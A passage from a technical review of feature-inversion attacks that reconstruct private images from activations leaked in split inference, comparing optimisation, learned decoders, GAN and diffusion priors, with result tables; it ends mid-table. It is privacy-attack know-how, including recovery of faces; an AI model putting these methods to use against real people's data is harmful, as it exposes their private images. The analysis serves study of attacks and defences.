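If the earlier layer with units for x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂ leaks activations of 3, 1 and 2, the candidate (1, 2) produces 1, 2 and 0, so its squared mismatch is 9. The first activation is too low and the second too high, so the search raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With a step size of 0.25 and neither penalty nor momentum, the next candidates are (2, 1.5), (3.25, 0.5) and (2.75, 1.125). Their mismatches fall from 3.5 to 0.9 to 0.2 as the search approaches the true input (3, 1).

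A search that starts at (−1, −2) fails. Only the x₁ − x₂ unit is active there, so only its error guides the search, which moves to (−0.5, −2.5). That unit now has the right activation, but the other two are still at zero, and no small change to the input activates them. The search is stuck in a local minimum, where no small change improves the match even though a perfect match exists elsewhere.

Matching adapts easily to a partial leak, because the observer can limit the comparison to the activations they have. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2015) includes this option in its formula. Matching works for any signal that changes smoothly with the picture. But the bits of a ReLU mask jump between 0 and 1, so step 3 has no slope to follow unless the observer replaces the jump with a smooth approximation.

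### How much survives at each depth

The 2014 experiments used 100 photographs and a close copy of AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, where each unit takes input from the whole previous layer. Reconstructions from the first few layers were almost copies of the photographs, and those from the later convolutional layers were increasingly fuzzy but still photographically faithful. From the fully connected layers, Mahendran and Vedaldi got arrangements of parts similar but not identical to those in the original. For example, reconstructions of a flamingo photograph from the last layers showed several flamingos, or pieces of them, in different places and sizes.

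This loss occurs because many different pictures produce nearly the same activations in a deep layer, not because the search failed to find a close match. The remaining mismatch was rarely above 20% of the typical distance between the features of two different photographs. It was 10.0% for the first convolutional layer, which gave a near-copy, and 8.5% for the last layer, which gave the flamingos, the worst likeness despite having one of the closest matches.

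Which of these pictures the observer gets depends on the penalty. When Mahendran and Vedaldi cut the weight of total variation to a hundredth, the mismatch in the last layer fell further, to 5.3%. But they report that with a much weaker penalty, the results barely resembled natural images. Their 2015 paper adds another mild constraint, borrowed from Google's "inceptionism" pictures. It shifts the candidate by small random amounts during the search, which makes the result crisper.

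### An untrained network as the prior

Total variation is a weak description of photographs, since it only encourages smooth patches. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, replaced it with an image-generating network that has had no training at all. The network g turns a fixed block of noise z into a picture, and the search adjusts the network's weights θ instead of the pixels:

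$$\min_\theta \|f(g_\theta(z)) - y\|^2$$

This should help because g produces natural-looking pictures much sooner than unnatural ones, even though the standard version has two million weights and can produce almost any picture, including pure noise. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted it to a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, a version with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. It fitted the first two much faster. If the search stops early enough, it has passed through natural-looking pictures but has not yet reached the unnatural ones that would also fit.

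The longer journal version of *Deep Image Prior* offers a tentative explanation. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole picture, so different parts of its output resemble each other, as parts of real photographs tend to.

On AlexNet, the deep image prior gave much clearer reconstructions than total variation. The difference was largest in the first two fully connected layers, where total variation produced noisy images and the deep image prior often produced interpretable ones. Ulyanov and colleagues compared the images by eye and give no scores, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The deep image prior's network isn't trained on photographs, so it can't fill in a face from other people's faces, which is an advantage when judging how much the activations leak.

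The main drawback is speed. Ulyanov and colleagues report several minutes of GPU computation per image, and the journal version uses 3,100 steps for AlexNet and 10,000 for VGG-19. They consider the approach probably too slow for most practical applications. Speed matters less to an observer who wants one valuable photograph than to one who wants a stream of them.

### Learned decoders and the blur they produce

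Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a separate decoder for each AlexNet layer they inverted. If x₁, x₂ and so on are now the training photographs, and R is a decoder with weights w, the training minimises

$$\sum_i \|x_i - R_w(f(x_i))\|^2$$

The decoder is trained by comparing its reconstructions with the original images, whereas matching compares their activations. The decoder doesn't need the weights or gradients of f. Training took 15 to 60 passes through the ImageNet photographs, after which each reconstruction took about 5 milliseconds on a GPU, compared with 6 seconds for matching.

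Training a decoder to minimize squared error makes its reconstructions blurry. Suppose two equally likely photographs fit the same features, and a pixel has brightness 0 in one and 200 in the other. If the decoder outputs 0, its squared error is 0 half the time and 40,000 the other half, an average of 20,000. If it outputs 100, the error is always 10,000, so grey is the better output even though it is wrong for both photographs. In general, the ideal decoder returns the average of all pictures that could have produced the features, weighted by their probability. An edge that could be in any of several places therefore becomes a gradual change in brightness. An analyst can use the blur to see which details the features determine, because those details stay sharp.

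The decoders' reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals, though they gradually lost fine detail with depth. Quality dropped clearly at the first fully connected layer, but colours and the rough positions of objects could be recovered even from the 1,000 scores of the last layer. Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a red apple in a photograph green or blue, and the reconstruction from those scores had the right colour each time.

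Matching with total variation had completely lost colour and position in these deep layers. Both methods started from the same kind of features, so the leaked features still contained this information, but matching failed to extract it. Evaluating the leak with matching alone would have underestimated how much it revealed.

A network as deep as AlexNet can also keep more detail than AlexNet does. Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet's layers together with the decoder for reconstruction instead of classification, and could then recover the input almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. This layer has enough capacity for the image, but when trained for classification it leaves out much of the detail.

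Decoders can also invert image features that have no usable gradient, where matching by gradient descent doesn't work. One example is local binary patterns, an older hand-designed type of feature that records only whether each pixel's neighbours are brighter than it is, then counts the resulting patterns in each part of the picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder reconstructed images from these features with a pixel error of 38% of the typical distance between two photographs.

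These patterns came from greyscale versions of the photographs, so the features contained no colour, but the decoder still produced colour pictures. The colours were often right for sky, sea, grass and trees. Some areas, especially people, stayed grey, and the colour was occasionally wrong. The decoder had learned the correct colours from its training photographs, so they are not evidence of what the features contained.

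### Sharper decoders

Blur is partly a result of how pixel error treats small shifts. If a decoder reproduces a pattern of black and white stripes but places it one stripe too far to the side, every pixel is wrong. A uniform grey picture has only half that error, as Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, point out. Their solution was to train the decoder on a weighted sum of three losses:

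$$L = \lambda_1 \|C(\hat{x}) - C(x)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_2 \log D(\hat{x}) \;+\; \lambda_3 \|\hat{x} - x\|^2$$

- The feature-space loss compares the reconstruction x̂ with the original x through the features C of an image network, usually AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. These features register that there are stripes but are not very sensitive to small shifts, so a decoder no longer does better by outputting grey.
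- The adversarial loss uses a second network, the discriminator, which trains alongside the decoder to distinguish its output from real photographs. D is the probability it assigns to a picture being real. This loss is necessary because many unnatural pictures have the same features as a photograph.
- The pixel loss is the squared error from before. It keeps the training stable.

Dosovitskiy and Brox removed each loss in turn when reconstructing images from the first fully connected layer. Without the adversarial loss, the pictures were very noisy. Without the pixel loss, the method still worked well but left artefacts at the borders. Without the feature-space loss, the pictures were sharp but didn't show the objects in the original photograph, so sharpness alone is poor evidence that a reconstruction is right.

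The table gives their errors for AlexNet. The first number in each pair is the pixel error, and the second is the feature error, measured by passing the reconstruction back through the network. Both are percentages of the average distance between two different photographs, so a reconstruction with an error of 100 is no better than another photograph picked at random.

| Layer | Activations | Matching with total variation | Decoder, pixel loss only (2015) | Decoder, three losses (2016) |
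|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional, pooled | 9,216 | 71 / 19 | 35 / not given | 43 / 37 |
| First fully connected | 4,096 | 80 / 19 | 51 / not given | 55 / 48 |
| Second fully connected | 4,096 | 82 / 16 | 56 / not given | 61 / 45 |
| Third fully connected | 1,000 | 84 / 9 | 58 / not given | 63 / 29 |

Matching has the lowest feature error and the highest pixel error, as each method's training or search target would suggest. The three-loss decoder has a higher pixel error than the 2015 decoder at every layer, but Dosovitskiy and Brox consider its pictures far better and describe those from the fifth convolutional layer as near-perfect.

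They also trained a larger decoder on pixel loss alone for the first fully connected layer. It reduced the pixel error to 46%, but its feature error was 79%. An observer who has the weights can check a reconstruction by running it through the network and comparing the result with the leaked signal, which a blurred average often doesn't reproduce.

### The first tests in split inference

In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) turned these methods into attacks on privacy by acting as a dishonest server. They split a classifier for 32-by-32-pixel photographs after its first, fourth or sixth convolutional layer, and tried to recover the photographs from the features that a user's device would send.

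In the white-box setting, the server uses matching with total variation, starting from a uniform grey picture and taking 500 steps for shallow splits or 5,000 for deep ones. In the black-box setting, it runs its own pictures through the device's layers and trains a decoder with squared error on the resulting pairs of activations and pictures.

In the query-free setting, the server has only its own part of the classifier and some labelled photographs. It has no access to the weights of the device's layers and cannot query them, so it trains substitute layers that classify the photographs correctly when followed by its own layers. It then applies matching to the substitute layers as if they were the originals.

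He and colleagues report these SSIM scores:

| Setting and what the server has | After layer 1 | After layer 4 | After layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box: the weights | over 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Black-box: the classifier's training photographs | over 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Black-box: similar photographs | over 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Black-box: random noise as pictures | over 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
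| Query-free: similar photographs and the architecture | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Query-free: similar photographs only | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Depth has a large effect in almost every row. In the white-box setting, PSNR falls from 37.6 decibels after the first layer to 19.5 and then 13.4 at deeper layers. He and colleagues found the deepest white-box reconstructions hardly recognisable. This is consistent with the SSIM of 0.16, which is barely above the 0.145 that Hoefler and colleagues got without any leak.

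Keeping the weights secret gave little protection when the server could make queries. With features taken after layer 4, a decoder trained on similar photographs did about as well as matching, which used the weights. After layer 6, the decoder did slightly better. Similar photographs worked nearly as well as the classifier's own training photographs, so the server doesn't need the originals.

A decoder trained on random noise did as well as any other after the first layer but much worse after the fourth. This is probably because the first split comes before ReLU, where the features are still a linear function of the picture, and a decoder can learn to undo a linear function from noise as easily as from photographs. Deeper layers have lost information that a decoder can replace only if it has learned what typical photographs look like.

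In the query-free setting, reconstructions from the first layer's activations scored 0.91 when the architecture was known and 0.16 when it was not. Many sets of substitute layers can lead to correct classifications, but only some produce activations like those of the real layers. Copying the architecture presumably makes a close substitute more likely.

He and colleagues treat any reconstruction with an SSIM below 0.3 as unrecognisable. They chose this threshold themselves, and it should not carry much weight. It separates two black-box attacks that score 0.31 and 0.22 in the layer-6 column, even though they see no significant difference between these attacks overall.

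They also recommend running at least one fully connected layer on the user's device. They base this on a layer-by-layer test on handwritten digits, in which reconstructions became much worse at the first fully connected layer. But the test used only the query-free attack, the weakest of the three. Dosovitskiy and Brox had already used a decoder trained on many photographs to recover colours and rough positions from behind three fully connected layers. The recommended split makes inversion harder, but this test doesn't show that the split is safe.

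### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the observer needs | Cost per picture | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with total variation | Weights | About 6 seconds on a GPU in 2015 | Local minima; wrong colours and positions from deep layers |
| Matching with the deep image prior | Weights | Several minutes on a GPU | Unstable searches on some networks |
| Decoder with pixel loss | Many pairs of pictures and features | About 5 milliseconds after training | Blur; guessed colours |
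| Decoder with three losses | The same pairs and a network for comparing features | One pass through the decoder after training | Convincing but incorrect detail |
| Substitute layers, then matching | The server's layers and labelled pictures | As for matching, after training the substitute | A substitute whose activations differ from the real ones |

Matching suits an observer who has the weights but no similar pictures, while a decoder is better for one who has pairs of images and features or wants to invert many signals quickly. Auxiliary data lets a decoder recover more from a deep layer, but it also biases reconstructions of unusual photographs towards typical ones. Matching with total variation or the deep image prior doesn't have this bias, so it can be a useful check on a decoder's output.

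Later work has relaxed several of the requirements in the table. *Privacy Vulnerability of Split Computing to Data-Free Model Inversion Attacks* (Dong, Yin and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack on split inference that needs no auxiliary data. Ren and colleagues needed about 4,000 pairs for their decoder, which is few compared with the whole of ImageNet. Other researchers have replaced total variation with generators trained on photographs.

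Researchers have also applied matching to newer networks, with mixed results. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) combined it with the deep image prior to reconstruct 64 photographs, taking 10,000 steps for each. They recovered pictures accurately from the lower and middle layers of VGG-19 and of DINOv2, an image network that processes patches of a picture much as a language model processes tokens. On the larger of two versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, the search was unstable and often produced a single flat colour. This probably reflects a failed search, so it would be risky to conclude that CLIP's features are safe to share.

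## Experiments with generative image models

A trained image generator is a much stricter prior than total variation or an untrained network. The observer searches for a latent code z instead of an image, so every candidate image G(z) looks more or less like a photograph, even if it doesn't match the private input.

### Searching for a latent code

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAN You See Me?*, brought this kind of search to split inference. Their attack, GLASS, uses generators from the StyleGAN family. These are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train against a discriminator, as Dosovitskiy and Brox's sharper decoders did. With y for the leaked features and f for the layers that produced them, the search minimises

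$$d(f(G(z)), y) + a\,V(G(z)) + b\,K(z)$$

Here d is the mismatch between two sets of features and V is total variation. K penalises codes that are unlike the random ones the generator received in training, because unusual codes tend to give distorted pictures. The constants a and b set the strength of the two penalties.

The search follows the same steps as matching by optimisation, but it starts from a random code z and works backwards through both the victim's layers and the generator to adjust the code instead of the pixels. It then switches to adjusting the style code w directly, which gives it more freedom. StyleGAN computes w, a second list of numbers, from z and uses it to control the picture at each level of detail.

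Suppose a generator for the earlier three-unit layer (x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂) can produce only inputs of the form (3t, t). If the leaked activations are 3, 1 and 2, the search finds t = 1 and the correct input (3, 1). But if the true input is (3, 2), the activations are 3, 2 and 1, and the best match is t = 0.93, which gives the input (2.79, 0.93). This is wrong even though the activations determine the true input exactly. The observer can detect the error because the squared mismatch never falls below 1.93.

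### Relaxing into the inner layers

Pividori, Grinblat and Uzal studied this limitation in *Exploiting GAN Internal Capacity for High-Quality Reconstruction of Natural Images* (2019), using BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. They worked from known pictures instead of leaked features, so any error came from the generator or the search. The search found input codes that almost exactly reproduced 1,000 pictures BigGAN had generated, but for 1,000 real photographs it found only pictures with related content that differed substantially. Since the search had worked on generated pictures, they concluded that BigGAN has no code for the real ones.

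Their remedy was to let the search change the generator's inner activations. BigGAN's first layer, G₁, turns the code into a much longer list of numbers, and the remaining layers, G₂, turn that list into a picture. After finding the best code z*, the search looks for a shift δ of the longer list:

$$\min_\delta \; L(x, G_2(G_1(z^*) + \delta)) + \lambda \|\delta\|_1$$

L is the difference between the target picture x and the generated one, and ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the shifts' absolute values, which favours changing only a few numbers. In the small example, a shift lets the search leave the line (3t, t) and reach (3, 2). With BigGAN, these shifts gave close copies of the real photographs.

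A large λ keeps the inner activations close to those the generator normally produces, but the picture may not match the target well. Without the penalty, the search matched the target through inner activations unlike any from training, and shifting them in any direction degraded the picture. This is a serious drawback for a leak because the observer has no target picture, so the generator can fill in any details the features don't determine with artefacts. Relaxing all the way to the output layer is equivalent to searching over pixels without a generator.

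### Progressive feature optimisation

Qiu and colleagues applied inner-layer relaxation to leaked features. Their method, progressive feature optimisation (PFO), uses the generator StyleGAN2, whose early blocks control the overall picture and whose later blocks control local detail:

1. Try many random codes z, improve them by latent-space search and convert the best into a style code w.
2. Improve w until the generated picture matches the leaked features as well as possible.
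3. Run w through the generator's first block and treat that block's output as adjustable. Change this output and w together to reduce the mismatch, but keep the sum of the absolute changes below a fixed limit.
4. Pass the result to the next block and repeat, until the last block produces the picture.

The main target model was ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of celebrity faces from the CelebA collection. Qiu and colleagues trained the generator on about 122,000 CelebA pictures of other people. The observer needs the target model's weights but no pairs of pictures and features.

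The table lists PSNR in decibels, followed by LPIPS, for three split points of increasing depth. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using features from an image network, and a lower score means the images are more similar.

| Method | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching with total variation | 24.1 / 0.266 | 21.3 / 0.413 | 14.1 / 0.642 |
| Learned decoder | 25.1 / 0.241 | 23.0 / 0.279 | 20.8 / 0.292 |
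| GLASS | 29.3 / 0.090 | 25.5 / 0.146 | 20.3 / 0.239 |
| PFO without inner layers | 28.3 / 0.106 | 24.5 / 0.168 | 18.2 / 0.301 |
| PFO with inner layers but no limit | 32.2 / 0.075 | 24.4 / 0.207 | 18.7 / 0.348 |
| Full PFO | 33.1 / 0.048 | 27.4 / 0.118 | 21.8 / 0.223 |
| Full PFO, generator trained on another face collection | 31.9 / 0.066 | 24.9 / 0.186 | 18.9 / 0.318 |

Relaxing without a limit helped at the first split, where the features are detailed enough to guide the search. At the two deeper splits, it barely changed the pixel error and produced a worse likeness than no relaxation. Relaxing with the limit helped at every split. How much a generator helps also depends on the observer's alternative. At the deepest split, the plain decoder came within about a decibel of full PFO.

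The last row of the table shows results with the generator trained on FFHQ instead of CelebA. FFHQ has 70,000 faces that vary more in age, ethnicity and background. The mismatch is mild because both collections contain only faces, but the resulting loss grows with the depth of the split, from 1.2 decibels to 2.5 and 2.9. At the deepest split, full PFO with this generator did worse than the plain decoder on both scores.

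PFO did much worse on pictures of objects. Qiu and colleagues attacked a classifier of CINIC-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a generator trained on the similar set CIFAR-10. PFO's SSIM was 0.362, 0.256 and 0.162 at the three splits. GLASS scored lower, at 0.258, 0.223 and 0.154. CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10 show the same kinds of object, so the scores are probably low because such pictures vary much more than aligned faces.

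The method also worked on larger pictures. It was tested on 224-by-224-pixel CelebA faces and the deeper classifier ResNet-152, with the generator trained on FFHQ. PSNR was 21.6, 19.5 and 16.0 decibels, compared with 19.4, 17.0 and 15.8 for GLASS. Without the weights, PFO has to search by trial evaluations, and its PSNR at the first split of ResNet-18 fell from 33.1 to 19.3 decibels. This is lower than even the PSNR of matching with total variation, which uses the weights.

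### Guided diffusion

A diffusion model is instead trained to predict the noise added to photographs. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A latent diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, does this with a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder then expands into pixels.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Visual Secrets*, searched for the starting noise from which a diffusion model would generate a picture with the leaked features. On features from the twelfth layer of ResNet-18, SSIM was 0.86, compared with 0.13 for a search over pixels. Searching only for the compressed picture, using the decoder without the denoising steps, gave 0.72. Skipping part of the generator therefore made the reconstructions worse, whereas searching over a GAN's inner layers had improved them. One likely reason is that the starting noise has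 16,384 numbers, as many as the compressed picture, while StyleGAN2's code z has only 512, so the diffusion model can describe many more pictures without skipping any steps.

Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, instead steer the denoising itself towards the leaked features. The victim's layers have only ever processed clean pictures, so a half-denoised picture xₜ would give unreliable features. At each step t, the method therefore first estimates what the finished picture would look like:

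$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Here ε_θ is the model's noise prediction, and αₜ is the share of the picture's signal present at step t, which rises from near 0 at the start to near 1 at the end. The formula subtracts the predicted noise and rescales the rest. The method then runs x̂₀ through the victim's layers and calculates g, the direction of change in xₜ that would reduce the feature mismatch fastest.

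Ordinary diffusion sampling adds a small random step σₜε after each round of denoising. DRAG mixes g into this step:

$$\text{step} = r \cdot \text{unit}\big((1-w)\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon + w\,r\,\text{unit}(g)\big)$$

The function "unit" scales a vector to length 1, and r is the typical length of the random step, so the guided step is no longer than an ordinary one. The guidance strength w determines how much of the step comes from the leak. At w = 0, the model generates an arbitrary picture, and at w = 1, the leaked features alone set the step's direction. Lei and colleagues use 0.2 and report that a much lower value makes the attack fail, while a higher one can make the picture less realistic.

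One round of guidance per denoising step does not match the activations well enough, so DRAG adds a little noise back and repeats each step 16 times. With 250 steps, this comes to 4,000 rounds, which took about 33 minutes. Matching activations with a total variation penalty took about 7 minutes for 20,000 rounds. DRAG needs the victim model's weights but no training pairs, and its generator is the publicly available Stable Diffusion 1.5.

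Lei and colleagues attacked two versions of CLIP and one of DINOv2, using 10 photographs each from ImageNet, FFHQ and COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). The table gives their results for the CLIP version that divides pictures into patches. The first number is MS-SSIM (SSIM calculated at several magnifications), and the second is LPIPS.

| Method | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
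| Matching with total variation | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.69 / 0.26 | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.39 / 0.59 |
| Matching with the deep image prior | 0.97 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.60 |
| GLASS | 0.91 / 0.06 | 0.71 / 0.14 | 0.39 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.58 |
| DRAG with Stable Diffusion | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.19 |
| DRAG with a generator of bedrooms | 0.95 / 0.04 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.54 / 0.39 | 0.40 / 0.49 |

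At layer 3, the untrained network of the deep image prior did slightly better than Stable Diffusion, because the features already determined the picture. By layer 12, only DRAG with Stable Diffusion still produced a close likeness. DRAG with Stable Diffusion did better on the last layer of DINOv2 (0.76 and 0.14) and worse on the last block of the convolutional CLIP (0.52 and 0.22). The test used only 30 photographs, so small differences between methods mean little, but the gap at layer 12 is large. That gap also supports the suspicion that the flat colours Onoo and colleagues got from another version of CLIP came from a failed search.

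The last row of the table shows results under a severe mismatch, with a diffusion model trained only on pictures of bedrooms. The mismatch made the reconstructions barely worse at layer 3, but at layers 6 and 9 the bedroom model did worse than the untrained network, and at layer 12 it was little better than total variation. These results suggest that the prior hardly matters while the features are detailed, but matters a great deal once they are not. Lei and colleagues make the broader claim that their method is robust to such mismatch, because it still ranked first or second among the attacks at layers 3 to 12. Some of the drop in quality may also have occurred because the bedroom model is a different and possibly weaker generator.

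In another test, DRAG reconstructed aerial photographs successfully, though Lei and colleagues show only example pictures. This is weaker evidence about mismatch because Stable Diffusion was probably trained on some aerial photographs.

A learned decoder can provide a starting point for the diffusion. Lei and colleagues trained one on half of ImageNet's training pictures, added some noise to its blurred output and used DRAG to refine the result. At layer 12, this gave an LPIPS of 0.17, compared with 0.36 for the decoder alone, though the decoder's MS-SSIM was slightly higher, at 0.74 against 0.73. *TrustCLIP* (2026) describes another shortcut, which uses an existing add-on for diffusion models to generate pictures directly from CLIP features.

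### FIA-Flow: alignment and a single correction

Ren and colleagues avoid the search altogether. Their black-box attack, FIA-Flow, combines a learned decoder with parts of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and needs one pass per picture:

1. An alignment network converts the leaked features into a compressed picture z_s, in the format that Stable Diffusion's decoder expects.
2. A second network, adapted from Stable Diffusion's denoiser, calculates a correction v, which gives the improved version ẑ = z_s + v(z_s).
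3. Stable Diffusion's decoder expands ẑ into pixels.

The correction is necessary because the alignment network's output has the right format but does not resemble the compressed version of any real photograph, so decoding it directly gives a blurred picture. Ren and colleagues train the correction by flow matching. For each training photograph, they compress the original to get z_x and draw a straight line from z_s to z_x. The network learns to predict the direction and length of that line from any point on it:

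$$v(z_t, t) \approx z_x - z_s, \qquad z_t = t\,z_x + (1-t)\,z_s$$

If one number in z_s is 0.4 and should be 1.0, the target is 0.6 at every point on the line, and a single step from the start covers the whole distance. During an attack, z_x is not available to the network, so it uses the prior to predict the correction that such an output usually needs.

Ren and colleagues trained on 4,096 pairs from ImageNet and tested on 1,000 other ImageNet pictures. The table gives PSNR in decibels and the share of reconstructions that a ResNet-50 classifier assigned to the correct one of 1,000 categories. For each layer, it lists the earlier method with the highest share. The earlier methods listed all match by optimisation with the deep image prior or a later variant of it.

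| Victim and layer | Best earlier method | Alignment only | FIA-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, early | 27.9 / 65.2% | 29.9 / 64.3% | 30.0 / 71.3% |
| ResNet-50, late | 13.6 / 27.3% | 20.4 / 4.4% | 20.3 / 36.8% |
| Swin-B, an image transformer, early | 25.2 / 68.5% | 26.6 / 53.6% | 27.3 / 70.6% |
| YOLO11n, an object detector, late | 14.1 / 14.6% | 20.6 / 4.1% | 20.9 / 23.6% |
| DINOv2, last block | 12.4 / 17.7% | 19.9 / 9.2% | 20.1 / 42.8% |

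For the late layers, the correction hardly changed the pixel error but greatly increased the share of recognisable objects. A guess from the prior alone would be right once in a thousand times, so the correct category must have been in the leaked features, and the correction made it recognisable to a classifier. This does not show that finer details, such as an animal's markings, are also correct.

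Using fewer training pairs made little difference. For the late ResNet-50 layer, 128 pairs gave a PSNR of 19.0 decibels and a share of 27.7%. The share was 31.1% with 256 pairs but again 27.7% with 1,024, so differences of a few points are probably chance. Dividing the correction into ten smaller steps raised the pixel error and lowered PSNR from 20.3 to 19.2 decibels. The classifier's score stayed at about 37%, but a language model that compared descriptions of the original and the reconstruction found the same main object in 38.3% of cases, up from 18.0%.

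Ren and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-trained attack on COCO photographs without retraining. It scored 69.0% on a measure of whether an object detector gives consistent results for the original and the reconstruction, compared with 50.4% for the best earlier method. COCO differs only mildly from ImageNet, since both contain ordinary photographs of everyday objects. Ren and colleagues do not report results for sharply different images, such as medical scans.

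Their score tables leave out DRAG and PFO. The only close comparison is at the last block of DINOv2, where DRAG had an LPIPS of 0.14 and FIA-Flow had 0.41. DRAG used the model's weights and half an hour of computation, and the test pictures differed, so this gap is weak evidence about which design is better. *DecoyFace* (2026) cites both attacks as evidence that identifiable faces can be recovered from features, but neither experiment measured whether a face recognition program would identify the person.

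### When the leaked signal weakens

An observer with a prior combines two kinds of information about each possible picture x: how likely it was before the leak, p(x), and how well it explains the signal, p(y|x). Bayes' rule multiplies them:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

With a precise signal, p(y|x) is close to zero for all but a few pictures, so even a poor prior p(x) does little harm as long as it does not rule out the true picture. As the signal weakens, more pictures fit it about equally well, and the choice among them depends on p(x). With no signal, the reconstruction is a typical picture from the generator.

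Suppose a pixel's brightness is usually around 100, with a standard deviation of 40, and a noisy measurement reads 160. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the best estimate is 156, give or take 10. If the noise has a standard deviation of 120, the best estimate is 106, give or take 38, so the observer knows little more than before the leak. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs the best estimate. At the higher noise level, its output for this pixel would have a standard deviation of only 13 across many pictures, compared with 40 in the originals, so the reconstructions fade towards grey.

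An ideal generative method would instead output a random value from the plausible range, such as 75 or 140. Its pictures would have normal contrast and detail at any noise level, but more of the detail would be random as the noise increased. Its average squared error would be twice that of the best estimate. The blur in a decoder's output therefore shows how little information leaked, whereas a generator's output can look equally convincing whether the leak was strong or weak. Real methods only approximate this ideal, and an overly aggressive search of a generator's outputs can leave visible artefacts.

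Research on restoring damaged photographs has found the same behaviour. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visible artefacts from realistic details that the measurement does not support. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026) reports that several diffusion methods produced sharp pictures by inventing content that contradicted the original, and argues that this is worse than blur. It also notes that a model of all ImageNet categories is a much weaker prior than a model of faces. *Weak Diffusion Priors Can Still Achieve Strong Inverse-Problem Performance* (2026) finds that mismatched generators can still do well on blurred and incomplete pictures, though it also shows failures.

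Zhang and colleagues varied the prior directly by giving the diffusion model a text prompt. They used features from a very deep ResNet-18 layer and 30 photographs with a background of sky, grass or snow. The average SSIM rose from 0.02 without a prompt to 0.59 with "blue sky", "a piece of grassland" or "snow" as the prompt. Most of that gain may come from the prompt alone, since a plain blue picture already resembles a photograph that is mostly sky. They report no scores for pictures generated from the prompt without the leaked features, so it is unknown how much the features contributed. In another example, a prompt about a yellow pickup truck described the victim's photograph poorly and did not improve the reconstruction.

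Using the features of four consecutive video frames together also strengthened the signal. Requiring similar starting noise for all four frames raised SSIM by an average of 0.39. This approach requires no extra knowledge of the scene beyond the assumption that it changes little in half a second.

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *From Split to Share*, tested how far a diffusion model can compensate for missing features. They trained it on pictures similar to the victim's to reconstruct pictures from the features of a single convolutional layer. The SSIM scores are as follows.

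| What the observer gets | CIFAR-10 objects | CelebA faces |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.952 | 0.840 |
| A third of the feature maps | 0.888 | 0.710 |
| One of three scrambled shares | 0.432 | 0.129 |
| The same, with training pictures from the victim's own collection | 0.472 | 0.159 |

Losing two thirds of the feature maps did limited damage because early maps contain much of the same information. The scrambled shares also have added noise, mixed channels and rearranged patches. When Liu and colleagues left out only the patch rearrangement, SSIM on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.432 to 0.909, so most of the protection came from the loss of spatial layout, which better training images could not make up for.

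An observer who misinterprets damaged activations can reconstruct an input less accurately than one who has less information. In one of Lei and colleagues' tests, a defence removed half of the channels in CLIP's last layer. DRAG first treated the removed values as real and searched for an image that would produce them, which gave an MS-SSIM of 0.08. With the same leaked features and generator, ignoring channels with unusually small values raised the score to 0.46.

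## Experiments with deliberately damaged features: masks, noise, rounding and gaps

Researchers can damage clean features in a known way to measure how quickly reconstructions get worse. They erase the magnitudes, remove units, add noise or round the numbers, and then try to reconstruct the input from what remains. Since they choose the damage, they can work out which parts of the signal an observer needs. A reconstruction can also be poor because the observer handled the damage badly, so the results depend heavily on whether the observer had a chance to adapt to it.

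### Separating positions from values

A phone that sends only its largest activations to a server must also send their positions so the server can match the values to units. Earlier privacy work concentrated on the values. Hoefler and colleagues tested whether the values or the positions reveal the picture by giving an observer each without the other.

They split ResNet-18 after the second of its four main stages, at a ReLU. The photographs came from TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64-pixel pictures in 200 categories. From the 8,192 activations for each photograph, they kept the largest 5% (409) and made several versions of the signal:

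- the positions with their values
- the positions alone, as a mask
- the real values on random positions, chosen afresh for each picture
- the real mask with its blocks shuffled, again differently for each picture
- a random mask with 409 marks, which contains nothing about the picture

If the leak comes mainly from the values, moving them to random positions should barely affect reconstruction, and the mask alone should be useless. If it comes mainly from the positions, the opposite should happen.

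Two observers attacked every version. One had the network's weights but no similar photographs, and matched features by optimisation with a total variation penalty. The other trained a decoder on 100,000 similar photographs to minimise squared pixel error. Hoefler and colleagues trained a new decoder for each version, with the same size and design except for the input layer. The table gives the SSIM scores, including the decoder's results on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs (160 by 160 pixels).

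| What the observer gets | TinyImageNet, matching | TinyImageNet, decoder | Imagenette, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
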